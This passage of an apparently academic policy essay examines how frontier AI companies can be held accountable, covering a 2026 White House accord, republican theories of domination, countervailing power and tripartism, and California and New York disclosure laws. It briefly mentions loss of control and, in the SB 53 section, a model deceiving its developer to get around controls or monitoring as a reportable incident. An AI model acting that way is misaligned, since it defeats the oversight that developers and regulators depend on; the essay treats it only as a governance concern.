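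The difference affected how Anthropic's safety framework applied. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that the models Anthropic had in mid-July posed a low risk of catastrophe, but considered it plausible that they had already crossed the company's early warning threshold. On November 10, five days after the review appeared, Anthropic said in a securities filing that it had met its threshold for AI-accelerated progress. It based this on what it expected from future models, not on what it had observed in current ones. Anthropic made the decision itself, though METR may have influenced the timing.

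Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR, argues in *Evidence about risk should be transparent* (2026) that better access alone would not be enough, because companies' claims about loss of control are too vague for anyone to verify or disprove. She wants evaluators to publish as much of their evidence as possible, so that other scientists can reach their own conclusions and companies cannot get away with choosing friendly evaluators. Redactions kept the November assessment from fully meeting that standard. Mowshowitz backed a proposal for Congress to subpoena the redacted material from Anthropic. METR needs Anthropic's consent to see documents, but a congressional committee can demand them without it.

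### The Joint Commitment of September 2026

On September 29, 2026, the day after OpenAI shelved its model, President Trump and six technology executives signed a "Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities". It is also known as the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, after the president's preferred name for AI. Amodei signed for Anthropic, and the chief executives of Google, Meta and the chipmaker Nvidia (Sundar Pichai, Mark Zuckerberg and Jensen Huang) signed for theirs. Elon Musk represented xAI, and OpenAI sent its president, Greg Brockman. Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, describes the four steps that each company agreed to take:

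1. Set up internal controls that monitor what its models can do and whether they behave as intended, during both training and deployment. The controls cover cyberattacks and biological and chemical threats, and should keep models from hacking into other systems.
2. Give an internal team the job of checking that these controls work and that somebody fixes any problems.
3. Have an independent external auditor or evaluator assess whether the controls work.
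4. Appoint an independent committee of the board of directors to receive reports from all of these people and make sure that the company fixes what they find.

Listed companies organise their financial controls in a similar way, but securities law backs their auditors, and nothing comparable backs this accord. Trump called it "morally binding" and said the companies had to police themselves, and Duball notes that nobody announced a way to enforce it. Rugaber, Weissert and Kinnard (2026) report in *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* that the companies were already doing some of these things or had promised to. The auditor's findings go to the company's own directors, and none of the four steps requires anyone to send those findings to a public authority.

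Opinions of the accord depended largely on what people thought of self-regulation. In *The Joint Commitment on Frontier AI Is an Innovative Solution*, Londono (2026) of the libertarian Cato Institute welcomed it as a largely positive step that left questions open. Alex Pascal, director of the Berkman Klein Center for Internet and Society, told reporters that only legal liability, regulation and an end to the race between developers would reduce the risks, because the American people bear the consequences of the developers' decisions.

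The accord has had some effect since then. On December 3, the administration's AI task force and the companies agreed that the companies would hire external auditors by December 31, with control standards and board reviews to follow in January, according to *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’* (Stan, 2026). These deadlines make it easier to notice when a company has not kept its word, but the accord sets no penalty for missing them.

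The signatories also wrote that over time "it may make sense to codify these steps into laws or regulations". That statement will make it harder for them to argue later that compulsory audits are unworkable. But a law that copied the four steps exactly would require an auditor to look for problems without giving anyone outside the company the power to stop a release.

### Accountability to owners and to people who bear the risk

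The managers of AI companies are already accountable to several groups. Directors can dismiss them, investors can refuse to fund them, and people harmed by their models can sue. Most of these pressures come from the owners or from people the company needs, but they also give some protection to everyone else. An accident that ruined Anthropic would wipe out its shareholders' investment, so they have good reason to want precautions.

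That reason becomes weaker when other people bear most of the loss. Paying for $1 billion of property damage, the threshold in California's law, would cost Anthropic less than a thousandth of its value on its first day of trading. A disaster could also do far more damage than the company is worth, and its owners would lose only their shares. A global catastrophe would hurt employees and shareholders too, but unlike most people they profit if the gamble succeeds. Cotra says that scientists outside the companies could also be harmed by a loss of control over AI, but gain much less than employees do from going faster. She expects that including them would lead the industry to balance speed and safety quite differently.

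People who own no shares in an AI company, don't work at one and have no subscription to cancel can hardly use the checks in this section. They can read METR's conclusions, complain and perhaps sue if they are injured. Public anger can also make managers more careful, as it may have done at OpenAI. So premise 2 holds in the modest form that advocates of regulation need, which is that the companies are accountable mainly to their owners and the people they depend on. OpenAI's decision about GPT-6.1 Astra may well have protected the public, but if its managers had decided to release the model, the public could not have used any of these voluntary checks to overrule them.

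## Domination: why unchecked power is objectionable even when used well

OpenAI used its power well when it decided not to sell GPT-6.1 Astra. But republican political theorists, whose tradition goes back to the Roman republic and has no connection with the American party, think that people who depend on someone else's goodwill are unfree, even if that goodwill is never withdrawn. If they are right, the public's lack of control over AI companies is a wrong in itself, whether or not a catastrophe ever happens. Someone who cares only about results would disagree, and would object only once a company chose badly.

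### The kindly master

In *Republicanism*, the philosopher Philip Pettit (1997) argued that freedom requires non-domination, which means having no master at all. A slave whose kind master lets him do whatever he likes is free if freedom means the absence of interference, which is roughly how the philosopher Isaiah Berlin defined it. On Pettit's account the slave is not free, because he can do as he likes only while his master allows it, and the master could change his mind tomorrow.

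In that book, one agent dominates another to the extent that it can interfere, on an arbitrary basis, in choices the other is in a position to make. By "arbitrary", Pettit means that the person subject to the power does not control it, whether or not it is capricious or unjust. He switched to "uncontrolled" in *On the People's Terms* (2012), as Thomas Simpson points out in *The Impossibility of Republican Freedom* (2017).

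*Domination and Subordination* (Pettit, 2026) says that interference includes removing an option, replacing it with a more burdensome one, misrepresenting it, or credibly threatening to do any of these. The Anthropic policy that Konwinski criticised would have misrepresented what users were getting. After Anthropic dropped the policy, users still depended on the company's willingness to treat them fairly.

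Berlin compared a person's options to doors and thought that freedom requires every door to be open, including those the person does not want to use. Otherwise a prisoner could free himself by learning to enjoy prison. Pettit (2024), in *Republican Freedom in Choice, Person and Society*, agrees, but adds that there must be no doorkeeper who can shut the doors at will. Simpson reports a similar argument for this addition. If only actual interference took away freedom, a slave could free himself by flattering his master.

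Someone can also interfere without dominating. In one of Simpson's examples, a man who wants to drink less gives a friend the key to his drinks cabinet and makes the friend promise to return it only on 24 hours' notice. The friend interferes by refusing him a drink tonight, but on terms the man set. Likewise, a law can restrict people without dominating them if they control the government that makes it. So a safety law does not dominate anyone merely by stopping them from doing something.

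Domination comes in degrees. It is worse when the power is lasting, when its holder can use it to do serious things, and when the holder faces few consequences for using it. An AI company that may face lawsuits and resignations has less dominating power than a slave owner. Pettit is mainly concerned with basic liberties, the choices people need to function in their society, such as speaking, travelling and changing jobs. He thinks people have enough protection when they can look one another in the eye without good reason for fear or deference.

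Roman republicans distinguished *dominium*, domination by private parties, from *imperium*, domination by the state, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Domination* (2018). An AI company's uncontrolled power over the public would be *dominium*, for which the usual republican remedy is law. But a state strong enough to restrain the company may also be strong enough to dominate everyone else.

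### Whether imposing a risk counts as interference

A master or a doorkeeper can stop a particular person from doing a particular thing. The managers of an AI company may not want to stop anyone from doing anything, even if their decisions make it more likely that a great many people will die. Raising that risk does not obviously interfere with anyone's choices.

In *Dominating Risk Impositions*, Maheshwari and Nyholm (2022) argue that imposing a risk can be a form of domination. One of their cases is from Chandler, Arizona, where in 2018 some residents slashed the tyres of self-driving cars that Google was testing on public streets. One of the cars had nearly hit a ten-year-old boy, whose mother complained, "They didn't ask us if we wanted to be part of their beta test". The boy was unhurt, so if the company wronged the family, it did so without physically harming them.

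Maheshwari and Nyholm argue that the company replaced the option of walking safely around the neighbourhood with a riskier one. This fits Pettit's definition, since he says that making a bad consequence of an option more likely is one way to replace it. The company could also do this at will and with impunity. Self-driving car firms had moved their tests from California to Arizona to avoid stricter rules, and no law required anyone to consult the residents.

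The philosopher Maria Paola Ferretti offers the simpler explanation that a risk wrongs people because it actually reduces their options. Maheshwari and Nyholm accept that this sometimes happens but think it leaves out who is in control. A person who drives recklessly and a person whose street becomes a test track may run the same risk of a crash, but only the second is at a company's mercy. The company could also impose a new risk next month, and Ferretti's account does little to explain what is wrong with that power before the company uses it.

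Their cases share three features: a difference in power, dependence, and a lack of control by the people at risk. Frontier AI has all three, and the dependence is more extreme. The family in Chandler could have moved house at some cost, but nobody can move away from a pandemic that an AI model helped to start. It is harder to say which choice the AI company interferes with. A test car makes walking more dangerous than staying indoors, whereas a global catastrophe threatens people whatever they choose. It seems right to reply that the company makes every option more dangerous and that people have to be alive to choose anything, though this stretches the idea of interfering in a choice.

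Domination does not require an intent to harm. Pettit includes the power to act with "negligent indifference" to other people's interests among his examples of private domination. He also says that an agent has the power to interfere only if it knows it has the means to do so. Managers who overrule a safety team's warning therefore exercise a dominating power, but a company whose model causes an unforeseeable disaster does not, however severe the disaster.

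An obvious objection is that this makes nearly everyone a dominator, since people who play frisbee in a park or drive to work put strangers at risk without asking them. Maheshwari and Nyholm reply that such activities may involve some domination, but that their benefits often outweigh it. That reply doesn't help much with AI, because the companies can also point to large benefits, such as better medical diagnoses. A better answer may be that drivers put one another at risk under rules that their elected representatives can change, while an unregulated AI company chooses the risk for everyone else.

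The theory also affects what counts as a remedy. Maheshwari and Nyholm think that paying people for a risk, or giving them new options in return, may leave the domination in place. They want those people to have a say in the decision and a way to hold the risk-taker to account.

### What research on digital domination covers

Much of the work applying Pettit's theory to technology is about social media. In *Digital Domination*, Aytac (2022) argues that social media companies dominate people as citizens, because they remove political speech largely at their own discretion and their algorithms determine which speech other people see. Aytac classifies domination by which choices the power affects, rather than by who holds the power, as Pettit does. A husband who controls his wife's work at home dominates her privately, but if he can also curb her political rights, he dominates her as a citizen.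 Aytac calls this "quasi-public" domination and considers it especially urgent, because citizens who cannot protest may lose control of the state that is supposed to protect them from everyone else.

Hamilton (2025), in *Digital Domination*, studies advertising as well as social media. In one example, a man hides his online search for an engagement ring so that targeted adverts do not spoil the surprise. Nobody has interfered with him yet, but he has already changed his behaviour because of the algorithm. Hamilton adds that national institutions cannot hold technology companies accountable because the companies work across borders and innovate too fast. He also discusses an argument by Jacob Sparks and Athmeya Jayaram that algorithms could reduce domination in government, because software has no will of its own and leaves officials less discretion.

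In *Making Sense of Digital Domination*, Maas (2025) objects that the debate focuses too much on online platforms. Maas argues that everyone in a digital society is dominated, because people increasingly need AI systems to exercise their basic liberties and ineffective regulation means that nobody can hold those systems to account. Maas describes this as a relation between the AI and the person, which is awkward if only an agent with a will can dominate. It may be better to say that companies dominate people through their AI systems. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes a similar reply by Pettit's allies to critics who say that markets or social norms dominate.

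These arguments apply to some of what frontier developers do. Aytac's would cover a company whose chatbot controlled much of what people read about politics, and Maas's would cover one whose models people needed in order to get a job or a loan. In both cases the company has power over people who use or depend on its systems, but catastrophic risk also falls on people who do neither. Maheshwari and Nyholm's account fits that risk better, although the companies they discuss make self-driving cars or collect personal data.

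### What would stop an AI agency from dominating people

An agency that can forbid a company to release a model has the power to interfere, so by Pettit's standard it dominates people unless they control how it uses that power. Pettit says a state dominates its citizens if it can stop them from leaving, treat similar people differently as it pleases, or choose general laws without regard to their views. An AI agency would seldom stop people from leaving, unless it could forbid researchers to work abroad. But it could easily favour some companies over similar ones, or adopt standards that nobody outside the government had influenced.

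In his 2024 essay, Pettit describes three kinds of control that citizens need. One of these, disciplinary control, limits what officials can do through the rule of law, checks and balances, and entrenched rights. It also requires officials to justify their decisions with reasons that all sides consider relevant. An AI agency would have to publish standards that applied equally to every developer with a comparable model, and a court independent of the agency would need the power to enforce them. The agency could refuse a release because the model gave expert help with biological weapons, but not because the company's chief executive had criticised the president.

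Contestatory control is people's ability to challenge decisions in the courts, in the media and on the streets. It depends on free speech and on information about how the government is performing. Aytac explains that, in Pettit's view, repeated challenges gradually establish norms, and officials drop proposals that would violate them. A new AI agency would have few such norms, so its early decisions would need especially close scrutiny. The agency would have to publish enough of its evidence for outsiders to argue that it was wrong, and then answer them.

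Letting the public inspect the evidence is difficult when it could help someone build a weapon. Pettit's framework includes public bodies that monitor other authorities, and one of these could inspect secret files on the public's behalf. Citizens would also need a way to challenge an approval, since they can seldom bring an ordinary lawsuit until something has gone wrong.

Selectional control is a say in who holds office. Pettit wants voters to elect legislators, but he prefers that officials with one specific task, such as judges or the people who set interest rates, be appointed, because elections would tempt them to please a faction. The head of an AI agency would therefore not need to be elected, but the appointment would have to be transparent, and someone would have to hold the head accountable afterwards. A head who kept the job only by pleasing the president would face much the same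 temptation as an elected one.

Some people will dislike the result however good these controls are. Under Pettit's test, a decision passes if they have reason to think it was just "tough luck" and not the work of a hostile or indifferent will. His example is a government decision to build a prison near someone's home. The decision can pass even if some officials were hostile, as long as the proper procedure would have produced the same result without their hostility.

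If a government seems to be punishing a company, a court can therefore ask whether the agency would have blocked the same model from a company friendly to the government. The people exposed to a model that the agency approved could ask whether it would have approved the same model from a company with no friends in government. For Pettit, dominating an organisation is wrong only through its effect on individuals, so the freedom that matters here is that of Anthropic's staff and customers.

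Pettit designed these controls for the citizens of one state, so they would not make an American agency accountable to people abroad. He treats relations between countries separately and thinks peoples should not dominate one another either. But a national AI agency would leave people in other countries dependent on its goodwill.

### The objection that any group could dominate anyone

Simpson argues that nobody can be free in Pettit's sense. Suppose a slave has three masters and is strong enough to resist any one of them but not two together. One master wants to attack him, and the other two refuse to help. Those two dominate the slave, because he is safe only while both keep refusing. Now suppose the third master becomes kind too. The slave is safer, but only because somebody's intentions have improved, and Pettit says good intentions don't make anyone free. So the three masters still dominate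 him together. The same is true of anyone who lives among other people, because some group of them could always join forces to overpower him.

Simpson makes the same argument about politics. Citizens must be strong enough to resist their government, or it will dominate them, but then they are also strong enough to crush any individual among them. The philosopher Niko Kolodny adds that they would not even have to act, because they could stop restraining the state and let it crush that person. If these arguments succeed, AI companies do dominate the public, but this is hardly worth saying because everyone's neighbours do too.

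Pettit replies that having a power is different from being someone who might acquire it. People with no plan and no reason to expect one another's help can't yet act together. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy compares a professor facing a class with a homeless man who walks into an expensive restaurant. The students could chase the professor out if they all acted at once, but no student can count on the others to join in. Each diner can expect the other diners and the staff to help remove the homeless man, so the diners already have a power over him that the students don't have over the professor.

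Pettit thinks citizens can check a government because the constitution gives them ready-made ways to do it, such as elections and lawsuits. It gives them no similar plan for attacking an individual, or for jointly ceasing to check the state. He compares them to drivers, who avoid collisions by following the rules of the road but have no similar way to coordinate an attack on cyclists.

The reply works well against the example of a crowd of strangers but less well against another of Simpson's examples, an Indian village where the upper castes once attacked Dalits, the people at the bottom of the caste system, for using the communal well. Every villager has since come to reject caste. Pettit can say that a Dalit there is now free, because nobody expects help with an attack. But that is only because the villagers' attitudes have changed, so goodwill seems to be part of what makes the Dalit free.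 Simpson concludes that freedom depends on civic virtue. Pettit accepts that laws work only if citizens are brave and cooperative enough to use them, but he does not accept that a powerful person's goodwill can make anyone else free.

Even if Simpson is right that complete freedom from domination is impossible, an AI company has a far more definite power over the public than a group that might form one day, because its managers can meet this afternoon and decide to release a model they already have. His argument is a stronger objection to the claim that good behaviour makes no difference to freedom. If freedom depends partly on virtue, a conscientious safety team helps to keep the public free, and OpenAI deserves more credit for its restraint than it would get under Pettit's theory.

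Pettit's distinction also applies to safety research, which can remove managers' power to cause a catastrophe by ensuring that no model could do that much harm. If the risk is low only because the managers are careful, they still have that power.

### The objection that the real complaint is inferiority

In a 2023 book, Kolodny offers a different account of what is wrong with having a master. He thinks that people mainly object to being someone's inferior, and that "lost freedom" describes this poorly. On his account, one person is subordinate to another when the other has greater power or status and this shows in how they relate, for example when the stronger person uses the power or the weaker one submits to it. The inequality is less objectionable if it is brief, limited or easy to escape. Kolodny thinks only human beings can be superiors in this sense, so it is a category mistake to rank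 a person below an organisation.

Pettit replies that slaves and the subjects of despots complain first of being vulnerable to someone's power, and only then of their low rank. He also thinks Kolodny's view lets goodwill solve the problem too easily. In Ibsen's play *A Doll's House*, the law and culture of the time give Torvald power over his wife, Nora. If subordination were the whole problem, Torvald could solve it by treating Nora well and regretting his power, without any change in the law. Still, Pettit accepts that both ideals are attractive and that extreme cases such as slavery and caste can support either.

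Pettit's account handles hidden risks better. Someone who has never heard of an unreleased model is not aware of being inferior to the people who control it, but the model could still kill them. Kolodny's account makes better sense of some other complaints. Maheshwari and Nyholm describe janitors at Amazon offices in San Francisco who, in March 2020, had to clean rooms that people with COVID-19 had used. Nobody told them, although the company had taken care to inform and protect its office staff. The janitors complained that the company valued their lives less than those of more powerful people. Someone who learns that a few executives have accepted a deadly risk for everybody could make the same complaint, whatever the size of the risk.

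Kolodny and Pettit would ask similar things of a regulator. Kolodny wants officials to act for impersonal reasons, live under the rules they make and answer to citizens, who should have equal opportunities to influence them. But Pettit finds it unclear whether Kolodny's account requires anyone to enforce these conditions, and he points out that Kolodny leaves open whether equal influence is necessary at all. Kolodny might therefore accept an AI agency with scrupulous officials and no outside check, which Pettit would reject.

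### Comparing a company with a regulator

Under Pettit's theory, an AI company that answers to nobody is objectionable for the same reason as an AI agency that answers to nobody. Pettit doesn't say which is worse, and he has no scale for comparing, for example, a lasting but mild power with a short-lived but deadly one.

According to Aytac, Pettit considers domination by the state a more urgent danger than private domination because a government that nobody controls cannot be relied on to protect people from one another. But this argument is about the state as a whole, and an AI agency is only one office within it. Aytac's own work also suggests that a private company can become powerful enough to weaken citizens' control of the state.

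The comparison therefore depends on what each party can do and who can stop it. If an agency gets only a veto, the company can still refuse to release a model, so the public is subject to two parties that can block a release instead of one. This protects people who fear the model, because both parties must agree to its release, as long as neither controls the other. It is worse for a hospital that needs the model, because either party can now withhold it.

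## Countervailing power: one power holder limiting another

Countervailing power is one actor's power to limit another's without replacing it. An agency that can refuse a release, for example, limits an AI company but does not take over its business. This offers a way to defend premise 5, because a regulator can offset the companies' power without being strong enough to run them. However, the regulator and the companies may prefer making a deal to opposing each other.

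### Madison's rival officials

James Madison wrote *Federalist No. 51* in 1788 to defend the proposed US Constitution. He thought written limits alone would not keep Congress, the president and the courts within their powers, so the structure of the government had to do so. Each branch needed the legal means to resist the others, and its members needed a personal reason to use those means. Madison wrote that "ambition must be made to counteract ambition". A president who enjoys the powers of the office will defend them against Congress, and the public can benefit even if the motive is vanity.

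In the same essay, Madison argued that if the president or the judges depended on Congress for their pay, their independence in everything else would be "merely nominal".

### Galbraith's strong buyers and unions

Madison's checks need a designer. The economist John Kenneth Galbraith argued in *American Capitalism* (1952) that in markets, similar checks tend to appear by themselves. Economists had relied on competition to protect the public, since a textile maker who charged too much would lose customers to another. By the middle of the twentieth century, a few giant firms dominated many American industries and had stopped undercutting one another, yet customers and workers were less helpless than the theory predicted. Galbraith's explanation, in a chapter that *The Essential Galbraith* (2001) reprints, runs roughly as follows:

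1. A few large firms avoid competing on price and earn more than they could in a competitive market.
2. The workers and businesses that deal with them lose by this, which gives them a reason to organise.
3. They also have something to win, because strong opponents can take a share of the large firms' extra profit.
4. Once organised, they can threaten a firm with a serious loss, such as a strike or a cancelled order.
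5. The firm gives up part of its gains to avoid that loss.

In the early 1920s, American steelworkers worked seventy-two hours a week, with a twenty-four-hour stint every fortnight when the shifts changed. Galbraith thought the steel companies' power had done more to create the steelworkers' union than any organiser's talent. Farm workers had no important union, because most farmers had little power over them and no extra profit to share. California's large farmers had more power over their workers, who kept trying to organise. In retailing, a big chain could limit a manufacturer's power by starting to make the product itself, or by leaving the manufacturer unsure of its next order.

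### Transfers, break-ups and non-domination

The steelworkers' union gave the existing steel companies a stronger opponent in negotiations. A transfer of power would have given the managers' decisions to somebody else, as nationalising a frontier developer would, and a break-up would have created more steel companies to compete with one another. Woodcock's *Antitrust by Interior Means* describes monopoly as an imbalance of power among the people who deal with a firm, including its suppliers, workers, shareholders and consumers. On that view, one remedy is to strengthen the weaker groups without breaking up the firm. Splitting an AI company in two would only add a second set of managers deciding on releases, and neither set would have to answer to anyone new.

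Countervailing power does not guarantee non-domination either. Pettit asks whether people control the power they are subject to. Shoppers do not control a supermarket chain that bargains down the price of cereal, and they benefit only if the chain has a reason to pass the saving on.

### Stigler's reply: the two powers may share the gains

In "The Economist Plays with Blocs" (1954), the economist George Stigler replied to Galbraith that two large powers may share the gains at everyone else's expense. Suppose a manufacturer makes a box of cereal for $2 and sells it to shops for $5, and the shops charge $6. A retail chain then grows large enough to insist on paying $3.50. If rival shops get the same discount, competition may push the shop price down to $4.50. If the chain owns the only shop in town, it can keep charging $6, and the discount merely moves $1.50 from the manufacturer to the chain.

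Economists still disagree about how often consumers benefit, partly because they have no standard model of bargaining between two large firms, as Snyder's *Countervailing Power* (2008) notes. Kirkwood's *Powerful Buyers and Merger Enforcement* (2012) is closer to Galbraith's view and finds that strong buyers often bring prices down if they have no monopoly over their own customers. Gaudin's *Vertical Bargaining and Retail Competition* (2017) models a manufacturer that negotiates with several retailers. When there are fewer retailers in the model, they often pay the manufacturer less, but shop prices generally rise because the remaining retailers have less competition.

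Alexander is more pessimistic in *Countervailing Power* (2020), a white paper for the American Antitrust Institute. The paper cites studies in which concentrated health insurers paid hospitals less while patients' premiums went up. Alexander thinks that a single seller and a single buyer will almost certainly end up working together, even without an illegal agreement, because a high price to consumers gives them more to divide.

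Kirkwood and Alexander agree that consumers do better when a strong buyer faces competition of its own. A chain passes its discount on to customers because they can shop elsewhere. For a regulator, the equivalent pressure is that voters or courts can punish it for giving up public safety.

### A bargain that leaves the public worse off

According to *Bilateral Monopoly, Two-Sided Markets, and the E-Books Conspiracy*, the buyer and seller in such a bargain first agree on the quantity that maximizes their joint profit, then use the price to divide that profit. Consumers can gain if the agreed quantity is larger than before, but neither the buyer nor the seller has to consider losses that fall on other people.

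Suppose an AI company would earn an extra $100 million by releasing a model now instead of testing it for another six months. The early release adds a one-in-a-thousand chance of an accident that would cost the public $300 billion, an expected loss of $300 million. A government department that buys many of the company's services can block the release. The company offers the department discounts worth $40 million, and the department allows the release.

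| Gain or expected loss, in millions of dollars | Company | Department | Public | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The department blocks the early release | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| The two make a deal | +60 | +40 | −300 | −200 |

A stronger department might extract $70 million instead of $40 million, but the public would lose just as much. The company and the department can reach a deal whenever the company gains more than the department itself loses, regardless of how much the public loses. If the department had to bear more than $100 million of the expected harm itself, the company could not afford to buy its consent. So the public should care less about how strong a regulator is than about how much the regulator would lose from a bad decision.

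Alexander concedes that consumers can benefit from bargaining as a group, though they almost never do so unless the federal government acts for them. The argument for regulation as a democratic check gives the government a similar role on behalf of people exposed to catastrophic risk. In the example, the department fails in that role because its officials consider the discount and ignore the danger. Stigler later developed a general theory of why regulators end up serving the industries they regulate.

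### Tripartism

In 1991 the legal scholar Ian Ayres and the criminologist John Braithwaite proposed a remedy that they called tripartism. They did not want regulators to treat every company as an enemy. An inspector who knows a company well and forgives small mistakes can often get better results than one who prosecutes everything. But the same long and friendly relationship makes it easier for the two to collude. Ayres and Braithwaite therefore wanted to bring in a third party, a public interest group, and give it three rights:

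- It receives all the information that the regulator has.
- It has a seat at the table when the regulator and the company negotiate.
- It can take the company to court under the same law as the regulator.

A group without the information might never learn that the deal was bad. Without the seat, it would find out only afterwards, and if it had no right to sue, the other two could ignore its objections. In the example, a group that faithfully represented the public would want at least $300 million to accept the early release. The company can offer only $100 million, so the deal fails.

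The company might try to win over the group's leaders for far less than that. Ayres and Braithwaite proposed letting groups compete for the role, so that a rival could expose and replace leaders who had sold out. A group could also be too strict, since it might be blamed for an accident but get no credit for a useful model. Some evidence about frontier AI is too dangerous to publish, and if only a few representatives with security clearance could read it, the group's members could not judge those representatives' work.

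### What a frontier developer needs or fears

Galbraith expected countervailing power to arise by itself in most concentrated markets, but he accepted that it fails when people cannot organise, or when demand is so strong that the seller can do without any particular customer. His theory fits catastrophic risk badly. The people exposed to it include nearly everyone on Earth. They are far harder to organise than the workers at a steel mill, and preventing a disaster would not win them a share of the profits. Someone will probably have to design the checks on AI companies deliberately, as Madison did for the US government.

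| Counterweight | What the developer needs from it or fears | What it depends on |
|---|---|---|
| Federal agencies | Contracts and relief from antitrust law; orders to suspend a model | The president, Congress and the companies' expertise |
| States | Corporate charters; safety laws and lawsuits by attorneys general | Congress, which can override state law, and tax revenue |
| Auditors | A report that outsiders believe | Access to the company, and often its fees |
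| Insurers | Money to pay large claims; refusal of cover | Premiums, and other people's assessments of the risk |
| Employees | Skill and knowledge; leaks and mass resignations | Salaries and shares |
| Civil society | A good reputation; campaigns and lawsuits | Donors, and whatever others disclose |
| Foreign governments | Access to their markets; fines and bans | Trade and security ties with Washington, and access to American models |

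An auditor that a company chooses and pays is the least independent of these by Madison's test, and the September accord leaves companies to choose and pay their auditors. An insurer has a better motive because it loses its own money after an accident. But it pays only up to the policy limit, so it has little reason to care how far the cost of a disaster exceeds that limit.

The states are more independent, since governors and state attorneys general do not owe their jobs to the president. Madison expected the state and federal governments to "control each other". But states still want AI companies to invest and pay taxes there, and Congress can take away much of their authority. Foreign governments are harder for either Washington or the companies to control. The European Union can require companies to follow safety rules in order to sell in its large market, but a small country has much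 less leverage. A foreign ban on a product also does little about a model that a company uses only inside its American offices. And a government may keep an American model out to help its own AI industry catch up, not just for safety.

### Employees as a counterweight

Staff often know about a dangerous model before any regulator does, and the company cannot build the next one without them. Ferreras (2025), in *Ethical and Safe AI Development*, argues that staff should therefore have a formal veto. Protecting whistleblowers is not enough, because a company can still offer departing staff generous payments and have them sign non-disclosure agreements. Ferreras proposes a second board, elected by the workers, alongside the shareholders' board. The two boards would choose the top managers together, and the workers' board could veto major strategic decisions. Large German companies already give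 workers half the seats on a supervisory board, but the shareholders choose the chair, who has the deciding vote.

A workers' board might have delayed the tests that OpenAI's staff warned about before the Hugging Face hack. But it would protect the public only if most of the staff wanted to. Galbraith observed that successful unions shared in the gains from their employers' market power, which is close to what Stigler feared. AI employees who own shares also profit from an early release, so the two boards could easily agree on a release that would horrify people outside the company.

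### Civil society as a counterweight

Charities, unions, churches, libraries and newspapers can embarrass a company, take it to court or persuade legislators to act, though they have no power to license a model. Stanger (2026) argues in *The AI stack's architecture is a constitution. It's being written without us* that civil society should found and govern an alternative to the companies' AI systems, because only an independent founder can write rules that bind the powerful. Stanger once thought universities could do this, but they increasingly depend on frontier developers for computing power and research credits. A body that a company creates to oversee itself also depends on that company. Facebook set up an Oversight Board for its content decisions in 2020, and the board's funding eventually exceeded $200 million. In January 2025 Mark Zuckerberg abandoned fact-checking and rewrote the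 platform's rules on speech without consulting the board.

Stanger's alternative is a federation of civic institutions in which, for example, each public library could run a small AI system under a local board. A first group of 100 to 150 institutions would cost up to $1.5 billion over three years, which Stanger thinks philanthropists could afford. By comparison, one frontier developer has committed $250 billion to purchases from a single cloud provider. The federation would give a large company's customers another option, which they need, but it would do much less for people threatened by a model they have never used.

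Taiwan has tried another way of deciding who speaks for the public. In 2024, after a wave of investment scams that used deepfakes, its digital ministry recruited 447 citizens through a text-message lottery to discuss what online platforms should do. Nearly nine in ten supported making platforms detect and label AI-generated content, and within months the government had written the group's concerns into an anti-fraud law. A company would struggle to build influence over people who had just been chosen by lottery. But the ministry set the question and the government decided how to respond, so the panel had influence but none of the rights that tripartism would give it.

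American practice is further from tripartism. Under a June 2026 executive order, developers can voluntarily give the government up to 30 days of early access to certain frontier models. A classified benchmarking process determines which models qualify. According to Stanger, a handful of companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, received the detailed framework privately, and the government will not publish it. The regulator and the companies can therefore negotiate while the groups that might object lack the information and have no part in the talks.

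### Counterweights that rely on the same evidence

Having many counterweights to an AI company can give false comfort, because most of them learn about a model from the company that made it. An insurer may use an auditor's report to set its premium, and a campaign group may base a lawsuit on the same report. If the company withholds an important test result from the auditor, all three can make the same mistake. Likewise, everyone who relied on the public version of METR's assessment of Anthropic lacked the same redacted facts.

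Government investigators can reduce this dependence by demanding documents, but they need to know what to ask for, and employees can tell them. In an open letter that Ferreras quotes, AI workers wrote that current and former staff were "among the few people who can hold them accountable to the public", but that confidentiality agreements stopped them from speaking. Letting staff take safety concerns to state officials and independent auditors would therefore strengthen several checks on the company, even if staff never got a vote on a release.

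## Disclosure: making companies report risks and incidents

A company is usually the first to learn that something is wrong with its model, and a disclosure law makes it share some of what it knows. Its managers still decide whether to train, use or release the model, but other people can respond. Legislators who read about a near miss can write a stricter law, and an attorney general can compare a company's promises with its conduct and sue if they don't match. Journalists can ask why the company skipped a test, and employees can recognise when a published statement is false.

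Frontier AI laws require a company to publish a safety framework in advance and a transparency report when it releases a new model. The framework consists mostly of promises. After something goes wrong, the company must also send an official an incident report describing what happened. This report is usually confidential, so hardly anyone outside the government sees it.

### The duties in California, New York and the European Union

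California's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025), in force since January 1, 2026, requires large frontier developers to publish a safety framework and follow it. The framework must explain, among other things, how the company assesses catastrophic risks, protects its model weights from theft and responds to incidents. Frontier developers must also publish a transparency report with each new model, and large developers must include a summary of their risk assessments and say how much outside evaluators were involved. The law also forbids materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk.

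Every three months, a large developer must send California's Office of Emergency Services (Cal OES) a summary of any assessment it has made of catastrophic risk from internal use of its models, including models the public can't use. The developer can choose another reasonable schedule, according to Cal OES's *California Cybersecurity Integration Center* page.

Developers must also report "critical safety incidents", which SB 53 defines narrowly. Three of the four kinds require actual harm: theft of or tampering with model weights that leads to death or injury, harm resulting from a catastrophic risk, and a loss of control that causes death or injury. The fourth does not require harm. It covers a model that deceives its own developer to get around controls or monitoring, but only if this happens outside a test designed to provoke it and shows a materially increased catastrophic risk.

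As first passed by the legislature, New York's RAISE Act barred large developers from releasing any model that created an unreasonable risk of critical harm. Governor Kathy Hochul objected that the bill imposed broad obligations "without adequate specificity", as Davis Wright Tremaine reports. She signed it in December 2025 on condition that the legislature amend it. The amendments of March 2026 dropped the ban but kept the duty to disclose, which brought the act close to California's law. The two laws now require identical frameworks and transparency reports, according to Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California*. New York also created an office in its Department of Financial Services with broad power to write rules, which California's emergency office lacks. Illinois has passed a similar law that adds audits.

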